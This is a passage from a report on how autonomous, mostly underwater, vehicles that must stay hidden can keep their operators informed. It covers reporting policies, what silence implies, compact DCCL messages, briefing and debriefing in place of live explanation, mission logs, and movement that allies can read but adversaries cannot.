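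The formula uses a message's type and timing but not its content, so a status report showing a failing battery gets the same priority as one showing no problems, unless designers give battery warnings their own queue. The formula also assumes the vehicle will use every opportunity to transmit. A hidden vehicle would have to weigh even its most important message against the risk of sending it, and would usually send nothing.

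Cleland-Huang and colleagues recommend that software raise and rank alerts according to the operator's role and the state of the mission. A ground station can do this when the vehicle is free to transmit, but a vehicle that must stay hidden has to do it on board, using the operator's priorities loaded at launch and any updates received since.

### When to report

A vehicle can follow one of four basic policies, or a mixture of them:

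| Policy | Exposure | What the operator doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled reports | The vehicle transmits at set times, even with nothing new to report | What has happened since the last report |
| Exception reports | The vehicle transmits only when something departs from the plan | Whether silence means success, loss or a fault that the vehicle missed |
| Reports on request | The vehicle transmits when asked, and the request may expose the control station | What has happened since the last request, and when to ask |
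| Receive-only | The vehicle sends nothing | Almost everything after launch, including whether orders arrived |

If the vehicle reports on a regular timetable, an adversary who works it out knows when to listen. The vehicle and the control station can instead share a secret, irregular timetable, so the operator still knows when a report is due.

Exception reports are rarer, but their timing can reveal what triggered them. If a vehicle transmits a few minutes after a warship passes, a listener may conclude that something nearby noticed the ship. Designers also have to decide how far a vehicle must depart from its plan before it reports. A vehicle that reports every five-minute delay may transmit more often than one that reports on a timetable, especially in bad weather, while one that reports only delays of an hour or more may do so too late for the operator to help.

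If the vehicle reports only on request, it transmits only when the operator can use the answer. In Schneider and Schmidt's trials, a computer on the ship polled the vehicles, which then replied in turn. A hidden vehicle would have to be somewhere it could receive the request. It would also have to check that the request was genuine, because an adversary could forge one to make the vehicle reveal itself.

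A vehicle that only receives doesn't expose itself by transmitting, but it also can't acknowledge commands. In the same trials, the operator's screen showed when a vehicle had received a command, because the vehicle sent back a short signal. Without that signal, an operator who orders a vehicle to abort can't tell whether it is returning or never received the order.

The sample missions in the British submarine competition use a mix of these policies. The barrier patrol relies on exception reports, but the operator of the vessel that lays a sensor package expects a "complete code" and has reason to suspect trouble if it doesn't arrive.

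### What an operator can infer from silence

How much silence reveals depends on how often a healthy vehicle would also be silent. Suppose that 5% of vehicles are lost by some point in the mission, and that a lost vehicle never transmits. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a silent vehicle is lost is

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × s),

where s is the chance that a healthy vehicle would be silent too. If the vehicle sends exception reports and a healthy one has nothing to report 90% of the time, s is 0.9 and the chance of loss rises only from 5% to 5.5%. The operator has learned almost nothing.

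Now suppose the vehicle was due to send a report, and healthy vehicles miss only 5% of scheduled reports. Then s is 0.05, and a missed report raises the chance of loss to about 51%. This gives the operator good reason to act, which the same silence in the first case did not.

Consecutive missed reports are often not independent, because whatever blocked the first may still be there for the second. In water about 20 metres deep, Schneider and Schmidt's acoustic links failed for tens of minutes at a time. A second missed report would raise the chance that the vehicle is lost to about 95% if the misses were independent, but to only 68% if a healthy vehicle that has missed one report has a 50% chance of missing the next. It is therefore better to space reports further apart than a typical interruption lasts.

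Designers may want to let the vehicle skip a scheduled report when an enemy ship is close. This protects the vehicle but makes a missed report less informative. If healthy vehicles skip or miss 30% of their reports, one missed report raises the estimated chance that the vehicle is lost to only 15%. The operator might reasonably wait, which would be a mistake if the vehicle had sunk.

Silence can reassure operators that a vehicle has no serious fault, but only if the vehicle is good at detecting faults. For example, if one mission in ten develops a serious fault, leaving aside lost vehicles, and the vehicle detects and successfully reports 80% of these faults, operators who hear nothing can lower their estimate of the chance of a fault from 10% to about 2%. If the vehicle reports only 20% of them, the estimate falls only to about 8%. Operators therefore need to know before launch both how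 often the vehicle fails and how reliably it detects its own failures.

### Messages of about 32 bytes

Engineers have long had to keep messages to and from underwater vehicles short, mostly because sound carries so little data, not to avoid detection. *A Compact Control Language for AUV acoustic communication* (Stokey, Freitag and Grund, 2005) presents CCL, a set of standard messages for the REMUS underwater vehicle. "Almost all" of them are shorter than 32 bytes. Some carry sensor data to the operator, and others are commands, from "Abort Now" to an instruction to survey a new area with sonar. Because the specification was open, vehicles from different institutions could use it to work together.

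Schneider and Schmidt report in *Goby-Acomms version 2* that many acoustic modems accept no more than 32 bytes at a time. The standard internet protocol would use at least 20 of those bytes for addresses and other overhead. The Compact Control Language (CCL) avoided that waste, but engineers had to write and test new software for every message they added, which was slow and led to mistakes.

Its successor, the Dynamic Compact Control Language (DCCL), builds messages from a list of fields. Schneider and Schmidt (2010), in *The Dynamic Compact Control Language*, gave each field fixed limits, so that the software could work out how few bits it needed. For a whole number between a minimum and a maximum, the size is

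bits = log₂(maximum − minimum + 2), rounded up.

A depth from 0 to 1,000 metres, recorded in whole metres, has 1,001 possible values. Adding a code for "no value" makes 1,002, which fit into 10 bits. A computer would normally use 32 bits for the same number.

The operator's computer needs the same list of fields as the vehicle, since the message doesn't include the fields' names or limits. If the two lists differ, the computer may misread the message. But the lists are easy to change. During a 2009 exercise off Florida, two vehicles had to circle mine-like objects together, and no existing message let them agree on how to do it. The team added a few lines of text to the status message, and the vehicles could then coordinate under water.

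That status message used 26 bytes for 20 fields, including position, speed, orientation and what the control software was doing. Schneider and Schmidt sent such messages at 20 to 2,000 bits per second, so a full 32 bytes took between about 13 seconds and an eighth of a second. To improve reception, they sometimes had small robotic kayaks follow 100 metres behind an underwater vehicle and relay its messages. This works well for research, but a kayak on the surface would reveal the position of a vehicle trying to hide.

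A field's limits can hide the values that matter most. The original DCCL sends the "no value" code both when a reading is missing and when it is outside the limits. If the vehicle sinks to 1,100 metres, a depth field with a maximum of 1,000 arrives blank, just as it would if the depth sensor had failed. Designers can avoid this by setting wide limits or adding a separate code for "beyond the limit".

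The second version of DCCL lets engineers write their own coding rules for particular fields. One such rule gives shorter codes to more likely positions. Schneider and Schmidt tested it on 24,420 positions that a real vehicle had recorded in 2010. The best version of the rule cut the average size of a position by 91%, from 96 bits (three standard 32-bit numbers) to about 9.

With this method, an unusual position takes more bits to report than an expected one. Even if the vehicle encrypts its reports, an eavesdropper could notice that one was longer than normal and guess that something had happened. Padding every report to the same length prevents this but adds back some of the bits the method saved.

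The language is now a separate project, GobySoft's *DCCL*, which also covers satellite and low-frequency radio links.

### A report in 256 bits

The reconnaissance vehicle's detour around a probable fishing net needed a table of seven fields when the link was open. The following message, whose values are invented, covers most of that table and adds the vehicle's general state:

| Field | Bits | What the bits can express | During the detour |
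|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 48 | Anywhere on Earth, to within a few metres | Latitude and longitude |
| Depth | 10 | 0 to 1,022 metres | 40 metres |
| Heading | 8 | Steps of about 1.4 degrees | North-east |
| Speed | 6 | 0 to 6.2 knots, in tenths | 4.0 knots |
| Energy | 7 | 0 to 100% | 81% |
| Time | 17 | Any second of the day | 09:30:00 |
| Mission phase | 4 | 15 phases | Travelling to search area |
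| Deviation | 6 | 0 to 62 minutes behind plan | 12 minutes |
| Reason | 8 | 255 listed reasons | Going around an obstacle |
| Sensor health | 8 | Four sensors, each working, poor, failed or unknown | Sonar working, camera poor |
| Main detection | 6 | 63 kinds of object | Fishing net |
| Confidence | 4 | 15 levels | About 80% |
| Next step | 4 | 15 listed actions | Return to planned route |
| Expected finish | 11 | Up to 34 hours ahead, in minutes | 2 hours 40 minutes |

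These fields use 147 bits and leave 109 free. Some of those must identify the type of message, which takes one or two bytes in the second version of DCCL, and some should hold a code proving that the report came from the vehicle. A 100,000-byte image, by contrast, would fill 3,125 messages of this size.

Shortening the report further can greatly reduce exposure, because under the square-root law the time needed to hide a message grows with the square of its length. With the earlier figures for a radio listener, a vehicle would need about 51 seconds to hide 256 bits but only about 17 seconds to hide 147.

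Position is the obvious field to shorten. If the vehicle stays within a square 100 km across and the operator needs its position only to the nearest 10 metres, the field needs 28 bits instead of 48. Fields such as deviation and next step are short because the operator already has the plan they refer to.

Other savings depend on assumptions that might fail. Schneider and Schmidt's 17-bit time code leaves out the date on the assumption that the message will arrive within half a day. If the link fails for longer than that, the operator's computer will put the report on the wrong day. Seven more bits would be enough to number the days of a three-month mission and prevent this error.

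### What a coded reason loses

Eight bits can be enough to report accurately why the vehicle acted. If it turned because its rule about nets was triggered, sending that rule's number identifies the cause as accurately as a long paragraph would. With a learned controller, a second program would have to pick the closest match from a list of reasons, and that match might not be the real cause.

Even a faithful code leaves out most of what the operator would need to question it. The code "Going around an obstacle" omits the 32-minute delay the vehicle expected if it held its course and the 30% threshold in its rule. The operator can look up the threshold in the plan, but can't tell whether the vehicle considered going south. If a net and a shallow ridge both justified the turn, a single code includes only one.

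The list also covers only reasons that someone thought of before launch. Suppose the vehicle turns because a sonar fault produces echoes that match nothing in its training. If its software has to choose from the list, it may send "obstacle", which is plausible but false. The list should therefore include "none of these", even though that code gives the operator little beyond a reason to check the sensor-health field.

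Rounding can also mislead operators. With 15 evenly spaced levels of confidence, the levels are about seven percentage points apart, so 95% arrives as 93%, and 99% arrives as 100%, which wrongly suggests certainty. Designers could place more levels near the two ends of the scale and around 30%, where the vehicle's action changes, and none at exactly 100%.

One way to recover lost detail is to send a short code first and let the operator ask for more. Murphy (2012) argues in *Progressively Communicating Rich Telemetry from Autonomous Underwater Vehicles via Relays* that operators who receive only "heartbeat" status messages can't fully understand the state of a mission, and he proposes sending data interactively and in stages. In an August 2011 trial, vehicles and ships used his method to relay images and other large data sets from one acoustic modem to the next. Each further stage requires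 another transmission, which could reveal a hidden vehicle, so the operator would have to decide whether a better explanation was worth the risk.

### Showing old data

The display should show when the vehicle made the measurements in a report, which may be long before the operator received them. In a 2012 trial that Schneider and Schmidt describe, an underwater instrument sent messages by sound to a surface vehicle, which relayed them by satellite to a station on shore. The station stored them until a research ship collected them. A label reading "received 2 minutes ago" could make a report that had waited for hours look recent.

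The circle of possible positions around the last report grows with time:

radius = error in the reported position + top speed × time since the report.

A vehicle with a top speed of 5 knots can travel 30 nautical miles during six hours of silence. Even if its last reported position was exact, it could be anywhere in a circle of about 2,800 square nautical miles, and after another six hours the circle would cover four times that area. The calculation has to use top speed because a vehicle that was moving slowly when it reported may have sped up since. An ocean current can carry it even further.

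Such a circle soon becomes too large to be much use by itself. A better display would also mark where the vehicle should be if it has followed its plan, with a smaller area around that point to allow for ordinary delays and navigation errors. The operator could use the smaller area to decide where to look first, and the full circle to decide which waters other forces should treat with care. The two need different labels because the smaller one is correct only if nothing has gone wrong.

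Other fields go out of date in different ways. If the vehicle last reported 81% energy and uses 4 to 6 percentage points an hour, the display can estimate that 45% to 57% remains after six hours. A ship it detected may have travelled much further than the vehicle has. Sensor health can't be projected in a similar way, so the display should show the last known state and its age, perhaps in grey.

Schneider and Schmidt showed their vehicles on a Google Earth map, with a line for each vehicle's past track and an icon for its current location. Operators could replay earlier periods, and the team found that a copy on the ship's bridge gave officers a much better sense of what was happening under water. The icon was a reasonable guide while reports came in regularly, but after six hours of silence, an icon marking one exact spot would mislead anyone who didn't check how old the position was.

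These trials showed that short messages could support a working display. They didn't test whether the choice of fields affected how well operators understood the vehicles or decided what to do. The convoy experiments tested the effect of showing the age of information, but only with a live link. There seems to be little direct evidence on which information would help an operator most when only 147 bits can be sent.

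### DARPA's CODE programme

Vehicles that make more decisions themselves need fewer messages from an operator. DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced a programme called Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE) to extend what existing uncrewed aircraft could do when communications were poor. DARPA (2015) explained that most such aircraft needed continuous control by a pilot and a sensor operator, supported by numerous analysts. The programme was meant to let one commander direct a whole team of aircraft, approving or rejecting the actions they recommended.

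DARPA's *CODE Takes Next Steps toward More Sophisticated, Resilient, and Collaborative Unmanned Air* (2016) describes a prototype interface that let the commander circle some aircraft on the screen, say "This is Group 1", circle part of the map and tell the group to search it. The software divided up the search and gave the group's old tasks to the other aircraft. Researchers also worked on how to show the new plan's effects on the rest of the mission. The software either carried out the plan at once or waited for approval, depending on rules set beforehand.

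In three weeks of tests in Arizona, up to six real and 24 simulated aircraft lost both communications and satellite navigation for extended periods, according to DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018). They started under a commander's supervision, then continued without live direction and looked for targets that weren't in the plan. A final demonstration in February 2019 used six real and up to 14 simulated aircraft, and the programme then passed to the US Navy. DARPA (2019) acknowledges that the real aircraft had about a tenth of the speed and performance of those the software was meant for.

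CODE dealt with an adversary who blocks communications, rather than with hiding from one. Its aircraft still exchanged messages, which a listener might detect. DARPA's announcements give no figures on how well the commander understood what the aircraft were doing. The team at the final demonstration followed the aircraft on a map, but DARPA doesn't say whether the map kept updating while communications were down.

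The CODE programme also made it harder for operators to know what an aircraft was doing while out of contact. Previously, an aircraft that lost contact went back to its last programmed mission, so an operator who knew that mission could roughly predict what it would do. CODE aircraft could reassign tasks and respond to new targets while out of contact, which made them more useful but made the old plan a poorer guide to where they were and what they were doing. When contact resumes, the most valuable report may therefore be a list of which tasks the aircraft dropped, which they added, and what prompted each change.

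## Explaining before and after the mission

Operators need to know the original tasks and how the software chooses between them to understand a list of dropped and added tasks. They don't have to learn this during the mission. The human-factors researcher Christopher Miller proposed displaced transparency, which means giving operators such information before or after the mission, when they have time to take it in.

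Miller starts from the premise that people use autonomous systems largely because they are too busy to do everything themselves, so an explanation often comes when the operator has the least attention to spare. Jamming, bad weather or, in deep space, signal delay can also stop it from arriving in time, and a vehicle that must stay hidden may be unable to risk sending it.

Operators already set goals and limits long before these vehicles act on them. Miller argues that explanation can also take place before and after the mission, as it does when people delegate work to other people. They agree on aims and methods beforehand and review what happened afterwards. In terms of the SAT model, an operator can learn the goals and likely outcomes before launch, and the reasons for particular decisions after the vehicle returns. The operator cannot learn the vehicle's actual state at a given moment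 from either discussion.

### Following a silent vehicle from its plan

Miller's example is the reconnaissance mission with an hour's travel, an hour's search and a decision point after two hours. An operator who knows this plan can work out roughly what the vehicle is doing without any message:

| Time since launch | What it is probably doing | Why | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0:45 | Travelling to the search area | To begin the search | Search starts at 1:00 |
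| 1:30 | Searching | To find out whether a target is there | Decision at 2:00 |
| 2:30 | Monitoring a target, or leaving | It detected a target, or it didn't | If monitoring, it leaves at 3:00 |

At 2:30 the plan allows two possibilities, and the operator can estimate how likely each is. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a target is in the area. The vehicle detects a target 80% of the time when there is one, and wrongly detects one 5% of the time when there isn't. If it has kept to the plan, the chance that it is monitoring is

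0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 35%.

Operators who received a one-word report, "monitoring", would know what the vehicle is doing. They would also know why, because the plan allows monitoring only after a detection. But the detection could still be wrong. With these figures, a monitoring vehicle has found a real target 91% of the time (0.32 / 0.35), and a vehicle that leaves has missed one 12% of the time (0.08 / 0.65).

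Other short messages carry more information when the operator and the vehicle share the plan. If the vehicle reports a fuel leak while it is monitoring, the operator can infer that it will have to stop early, and can estimate where it is and how much range it needs to get home. An operator who missed the report of a detection might ask, "Why are you monitoring?" Miller points out that this question identifies the missing fact.

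The plan has to be precise enough for the operator to predict what the vehicle is doing while it is silent. Suppose the vehicle is scheduled to search an area from 1:00 to 2:00 but arrives 15 minutes late. It could stop at 2:00 or search for the full hour, until 2:15. An operator who assumes the wrong one will be wrong about what the vehicle is doing at 2:10. Planners also need to set limits, such as how far the vehicle may follow a target and how much energy it must keep for the journey home. With these limits, the operator can rule out some actions during silence if the vehicle is working properly.

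### Explanation as the repair of a model

Miller's account of why preparation and review can replace messages draws on research into automated planning. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, criticise software that explains its decisions only in its own terms, which they call a soliloquy. The person has a model of the task too, including the starting situation, the goals, and what each action requires, achieves and costs. If the machine's plan is also the best plan in the person's model, it needs no explanation. If it isn't, the machine should supply whatever facts would make it so. This is model reconciliation. An explanation is complete when

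cost of the machine's plan = lowest cost of any plan,

with both costs calculated in the person's corrected model.

Suppose the reconnaissance vehicle can reach its search area through a channel 4 nautical miles long or by a 5-mile route around an island. It travels at 4 knots, so the operator expects it to take the channel and arrive in 60 minutes. The log later shows that it went around the island, which took 75 minutes. The operator didn't know that when the vehicle reached the channel, it had measured cloudy water, a slightly low battery and a current of 1.5 knots against it.

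The explanation only needs to mention the current. It would have cut the vehicle's speed over the seabed to 2.5 knots, so going through the channel would have taken 96 minutes. Once the operator knows about the current, going around the island is the best plan in their model too. The cloudy water and the battery level don't affect the comparison between the routes.

The same calculation shows that the vehicle will go around if the current against it exceeds 0.8 knots. An operator who learned this rule before launch and had a good forecast of the current could predict the detour while the vehicle stayed silent.

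A very short explanation can fail later, when the person learns more. Chakraborti and colleagues give the example of a Fetch robot, which must tuck in its arm and lower its body before it moves, or it may topple over. Someone who expects it to pick up a block and drive off sees no point in tucking the arm, because they don't know three facts: moving requires a tucked arm, moving requires a lowered body, and tucking the arm also lowers the body. Telling them only that moving requires a tucked arm is enough to make the robot's plan look best. But if they then learn that moving also requires a lowered body, and still don't know that tucking the arm lowers it, the plan seems to be missing a step.

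The researchers therefore define a longer kind of explanation, which stays valid whatever else the person learns about the robot's model. An operator who will work with the same vehicle for years probably needs this kind, and there is time to give it before or after a mission. People's preferences matter as well as length. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) notes that several explanations may be equally short, and that people value them differently even when they are equivalent in theory.

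The same group tested these explanations on people in a follow-up, also called *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018). Twenty-seven participants played the commander of a search-and-rescue robot whose map differed from theirs. They judged whether its route was the best available, gaining 50 points for a right answer and losing 20 for a wrong one. They could give up 5 points to see an explanation, presented as corrections to their map. Participants who asked for one usually judged the route correctly.

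In another part of the study, participants had to explain a route to a teammate whose map was outdated. Most listed every difference between the maps, unless the researchers had asked them to give as little information as possible. Some explanations left out anything the teammate could work out from seeing the route succeed. For example, if a robot has already driven down a corridor that the map shows as blocked by rubble, the teammate can tell that the corridor is clear. An explanation after a mission can therefore sometimes be shorter than one before it.

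A machine can also avoid the need for explanations by doing what the person expects, but this can make its routes less efficient. On the rescue maps, the robot's best routes had an average cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 corrections to explain. Routes that matched the person's map needed no corrections but had a cost of 16, and compromise routes needed one correction and had a cost of 8.5. A much less efficient route might be worth taking for its predictability when a vehicle can't explain itself, particularly if friendly ships are avoiding the area where they expect it to be. But following the expected route doesn't always make the vehicle predictable. If the reconnaissance vehicle had taken the channel as expected, it would still have arrived 36 minutes later than the operator thought.

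These results come from small maps and software that had an exact copy of each participant's map. In a real mission, the operator's model is in their head, and the 2017 paper assumes that the machine has a copy of it. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, raise a further difficulty with systems that learn from data, whose internal representations may not translate into human terms. For example, an operator could not add a pattern of activity in a neural network to their model of the mission as easily as a current of 1.5 knots.

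### From rehearsal to revision

Barber, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Multimodal, Adaptable, and Dynamic Human Autonomy Team Relationships*, turn displaced transparency into a routine in which operators train once, then repeat a cycle of briefing, mission and review. Training covers the system's purpose and intended behavior as well as which buttons to press. The briefing covers how the system will approach the particular task. The researchers are applying this routine to a system that defends against small drones and may act without waiting for approval. Its automatic actions can confuse operators who don't know what triggers them, and a briefing could explain those triggers.

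Before a hidden vehicle leaves, its operator could rehearse the mission in a simulator and predict what the vehicle will do at each decision point. Miller notes that people who think they already understand the machine may not ask for an explanation, even when they are wrong. A wrong prediction reveals the misunderstanding while there is still time to correct it.

Rehearsals should also include varied problems, such as late arrivals, false detections and failed sensors. *Training Adaptive Teams* (2010), a study involving an uninhabited air vehicle, supports such "perturbation training", in which instructors disrupt a team's usual way of working together. Teams can apply what they learn from these disruptions to new real-world situations. If a rehearsal leads planners to change a branch or a limit, they need to load the new version onto the vehicle and give the operator the same version.

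When the vehicle returns, engineers copy its log before anyone updates the software. The operator then watches a replay of the mission and again predicts each decision before seeing it. If a prediction is wrong, the reviewers look for what explains the difference and decide whether to correct the operator's understanding or the vehicle. For example, if the vehicle went around an island because of a real current, the operator should learn the rule about currents. If the current meter was faulty, the operator's expectation was reasonable and the vehicle needs repair.

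### What a log must hold

A track on a chart shows that the vehicle went around the island but not why. To reconstruct what it sensed and how it decided, reviewers need several kinds of record, all timed by the same clock:

- Sensor data, detailed enough to run through the classifier again, with the results of each sensor's self-tests.
- The software's interpretation of those data, including the objects it dismissed and the probability it gave to each label.
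- The options it compared, their expected costs, and any rule or limit that decided between them.
- The commands it sent to the motors and rudders, and how the vehicle actually moved. A jammed rudder can turn a vehicle when no software has told it to turn.
- The exact versions of the software, learned values, rules and plan, any orders that arrived during the mission, and the starting values of any random number generators.

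Engineers can test whether the log is complete by replaying it through the same software in a simulator. If the software makes the same decision, they can use the log to test whether an explanation is faithful. If it makes a different decision, the log probably lacks something that influenced the vehicle. A learned controller may have no options or rules to record, so its log would contain only the evidence from which engineers could build an explanation.

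Storage limits how much the vehicle can keep. Sensors that produce 10 megabytes a second would generate about 78 terabytes in three months. The vehicle could save space by keeping full data only for the few minutes around each decision, but reviewers would then learn nothing about ships the software never noticed, because those ships led to no decision. If the vehicle also kept full data for a random tenth of the remaining time, reviewers could expect to find about a tenth of the missed ships and could estimate how many others there were.

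### When an adversary captures the vehicle

The better a log explains a vehicle to its operator, the more useful it is to an adversary who captures it. The log could reveal what the vehicle detected, what it missed and how far its sensors reach. It could also reveal the vehicle's decision rules. For example, an adversary who learned that the vehicle avoids anything with more than a 30% chance of being a net could use decoys to steer it. The plan might show where other vehicles are going, and any secrets stored for sending hidden messages could expose later reports.

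Encryption can protect much of the log. Designers can give the vehicle a key that encrypts new entries but can't decrypt old ones, and keep the decryption key ashore. This doesn't protect data the computer is still using, or the rules and learned values the software must read while it runs. Planners can reduce the damage by loading only what the mission requires.

The vehicle could also erase its log if it detects a capture attempt. That would protect the secrets but destroy the evidence of how the vehicle was caught, and a false alarm would erase the record of a successful mission.

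Capture and sinking also distort what operators learn, because operators receive logs only from vehicles that return. Suppose a fault occurs in 10 missions out of 100, and half of the vehicles with the fault never return, compared with 2% of the others. Operators would then have about 93 logs, five of which show the fault. From the logs alone, they would estimate the fault rate at about 5%, roughly half the true figure.

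### Evidence from human teams

Much of the case for replacing messages with preparation rests on research into human teams. *Team Coordination as a Model for Multi-Agent Interaction Training* (Serfaty, 1996) describes an experiment with 60 military officers, in teams of five, in a simulated combat information centre, from which officers direct a warship's operations. Each team had to combine ambiguous information and carry out a mission. The researchers trained teams to change how they coordinated as stress increased. They expected that as the workload rose, well-trained teams would rely less on explicit coordination and more on anticipating one another's needs.

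The training improved the teams' performance, especially under high stress, and the improvement was linked to a marked change in how they communicated. Miller cites a 1999 paper by Entin and Serfaty as evidence that high-performing teams often communicate less than other teams.

In this line of research, however, members of effective teams still communicate, often sending information before a colleague asks for it. A hidden vehicle can't safely do that. Officers can also anticipate each other partly because they have similar training and experience. A vehicle's software doesn't share that background with its operator, so designers and trainers have to build common ground deliberately.

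The figures for review after a mission are better. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli combined studies of debriefing that covered 46 samples and 2,136 people, and found that debriefs improved effectiveness by about 25% on average (d = 0.67). This means the average result with a debrief was 0.67 standard deviations above the average without one. On a bell curve, that is a rise from the 50th percentile of results without a debrief to about the 75th. The 25% may therefore describe this rise in rank rather than a 25% increase in what teams got done.

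Debriefing a vehicle differs from debriefing a person. In a human team, the subordinate also learns from the discussion, whereas a vehicle will repeat its mistake unless engineers change it or its software can learn from the review. People's accounts of their own decisions are often rationalisations, and Miller suggests that even these can help a group settle on common ways of thinking. He also warns that such agreement can turn into groupthink or lead a team to accept dangerous habits as normal. With a vehicle, a plausible but false account would only make the operator worse at predicting it. But reviewers can check a vehicle's account against its log, which they can't do with a colleague's memory.

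### Studies of people and machines

Miller offered his proposal as predictions to test. He expected that operators who had reconciled their models with the machine's would need fewer messages for the same situation awareness and would make better guesses, even in unplanned situations. He suggested a simple experiment in which a robot fetches a medical kit from one of several rooms. Researchers could vary what the person and the robot each know about where the kits are and how the robot chooses between them.

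Barber and colleagues wrote in 2022 that earlier studies had not evaluated the effects of transparency outside the task. They proposed an experiment with six groups. One would receive transparent information in training and before, during and after each mission, and another would receive none. Each of the other four would go without it at just one of those stages. Their paper describes the design but reports no results.

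The group that receives nothing extra during the mission would most resemble operators of a hidden vehicle. Comparing it with the group that receives everything would show how much a well-prepared operator loses by getting no extra information during the mission. Comparing it with the group that receives nothing would show how much training, briefing and review achieve together. But no group would receive only a briefing or only a review, so the experiment couldn't show how well either works alone. Barber and colleagues also point out that some information can't be withheld, because operators need it to do the task.

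*Trust your MUM* (Schmitz and Braun, 2025), a German study, reports interviews with 21 potential operators about what they would want from a vehicle that is often out of contact. The vehicle, the Large Modifiable Underwater Mothership (MUM), is powered by fuel cells and under development for long autonomous missions. Some of those missions would take it under Arctic ice, which would cut it off from its operators much as emission control does. The interviewees worked in fields such as marine research, offshore energy and ship safety.

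Several of them described something close to displaced transparency. One expected a lot of planning before a mission, after which the operator would press a button to start it. Another wanted the vehicle to present its plan for the day, the weather and the reasons the plan was likely to succeed. There was also a demand that operators know the vehicle's weak points and limits by heart.

One interviewee felt that he would remain in control even after sending the vehicle out of range, because sending it was his decision. Yet he also wanted an emergency stop button and the option to intervene, neither of which is available out of range. Schmitz and Braun conclude that people give up control more willingly if they keep a sense of agency. This is encouraging, but a thorough briefing could also make operators feel in control without making the vehicle any more reliable.

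Schmitz and Braun say their findings can't be generalised to a wider population. The interviews, held between November 2022 and March 2023, also recorded what people expected of a future vehicle, but they didn't test whether planning or review would help anyone predict what it does.

### Where preparation and review fall short

A review can't correct the mission that has just ended. If the reconnaissance vehicle mistook its target for a fishing boat and left, the operator may learn why a day later, when the target is gone. The lesson is useful only if it applies to a later mission.

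Plans help least when something unforeseen happens, which is also when an operator most needs to know what the vehicle is doing. Some of the German interviewees doubted that a vehicle could handle situations outside its training, and one noted that the sea produces an endless variety of them. Miller hopes that planning together will teach people how their partner approaches problems, so they can predict its behaviour even after the plan has failed. That seems plausible for a human partner or for software with a few clear priorities, but much less certain for a learned controller, which may behave sensibly in every rehearsal and then very differently in a new situation.

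More branches would cover more situations, but the operator would soon be unable to remember them all. Ten successive yes-or-no decisions give 1,024 possible courses for the mission. Miller leaves open how much planning is worth the effort. For cases that fit no branch, designers could add a simple fallback, such as going to an agreed waiting area. The operator could then predict what the vehicle would do in those cases, provided it recognised that no branch applied.

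If a software update lowers the threshold for avoiding nets from 30% to 20%, an operator who learned the old rule will confidently expect the vehicle to hold its course when it is about to turn. Engineers can look for such changes by running old logs through both versions. If 12 of 200 recorded decisions come out differently, the operator can rehearse those 12 before the next launch. But the old logs contain only situations the vehicle has already met. They also become a poor guide after the first changed decision, because they record what the vehicle sensed on its old route, not what it would have sensed on the new one.

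## Movement that allies can read and adversaries cannot

An operator who has rehearsed a vehicle's decisions can also follow the mission through an ally who sees the vehicle move. But adversaries can learn from its movement too, even if it transmits nothing. When the reconnaissance vehicle settles near its target, the adversary may learn as much as the ally. Researchers have therefore looked for movements that are informative to one observer but ambiguous to another.

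Most of this research assumes that the adversary has already noticed the vehicle and only needs to work out where it is going. For a vehicle that must stay undetected, these movements are therefore mainly a fallback for when it has been noticed. They also inform only allies close enough to watch, who then need a safe way to tell an operator on shore what they saw.

### Predictable and legible movement

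Movement is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect. It is legible if an observer can quickly and confidently infer the goal from it. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) found that the two can conflict. A direct route is usually predictable, but when two possible goals lie close together, direct routes to them look much alike. The vehicle then has to swing away from the wrong goal to show which one it is heading for.

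Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, give a formula for what an observer should infer. It assumes that the observer expects efficient routes, and that each extra unit of cost makes a route about 2.7 times less likely. The cost of the path so far is the same whatever the goal, so it cancels out, leaving

P(goal | path so far) ∝ P(goal) × exp(lowest cost from the start to the goal − lowest cost from here to the goal).

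A goal therefore becomes more likely the closer the vehicle gets to it, compared with how close it gets to the others.

Suppose the reconnaissance vehicle is going to search area A, which lies 10 nautical miles north and 3 miles east of its starting point. Area B is equally far north but 3 miles west. The observer considers both equally likely at first, and cost is simply distance in miles. The table compares four routes:

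| Route to A | Chance the observer gives A after 5 miles | Total length |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to A | 80% | 10.4 miles |
| East of the direct line, then north | 92% | 11.0 miles |
| Due north, then towards A | 50% | 10.8 miles |
| Towards B, then across to A | 8% | 13.5 miles |

The eastern route is the most legible and adds about half a mile. The route due north is an example of obfuscation, since the observer cannot tell whether the vehicle is heading for A or B. The last route is a decoy. It is 29% longer than the direct route and stops misleading the observer about 4 miles from A, where the vehicle becomes nearer to A than to B. Sreedharan and colleagues describe the same limit in general terms: every goal is surrounded by an area where it becomes the most likely goal, so a deception can last only until the vehicle enters that area.

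To compare whole routes, Dragan and Srinivasa average the probability that the observer gives the true goal, G*, over a journey lasting T, and give more weight to the early part:

legibility = ∫ P(G* | path up to t) × (T − t) dt / ∫ (T − t) dt.

In a test of these ideas, 432 people recruited online watched videos of a simulated dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human reaching for one of two objects. Some participants stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal, and scored more for an early correct answer. They averaged 6.75 with the legible movements and 5.73 with the predictable ones, a statistically significant but small difference. Random guessing would have scored 2.5.

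Other participants imagined the movement before they saw it, then rated how well the video matched. The direct movement matched better for the dot and the human, but not for HERB. The researchers asked five more people how they expected HERB to move and got five different answers. One thought its hand was so big that it would knock over the other object, and another expected it to move one joint at a time. A designer's idea of an efficient route may likewise differ from an operator's, especially for an unfamiliar vehicle. A briefing could reduce that difference.

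Exaggeration makes movement more legible only up to a point, even though the formula rates ever wider swings away from the wrong goal as more legible. In *Generating Legible Motion* (2013), Dragan and Srinivasa found that very exaggerated movements confused people and made them less confident that they knew the robot's intent. An observer may conclude that the robot is broken or pursuing some other goal. The researchers therefore limit how inefficient the route can be. Exaggeration also doesn't help when the true goal lies between two others, because swinging away from one suggests the other.

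### Observers who see only part of what happens

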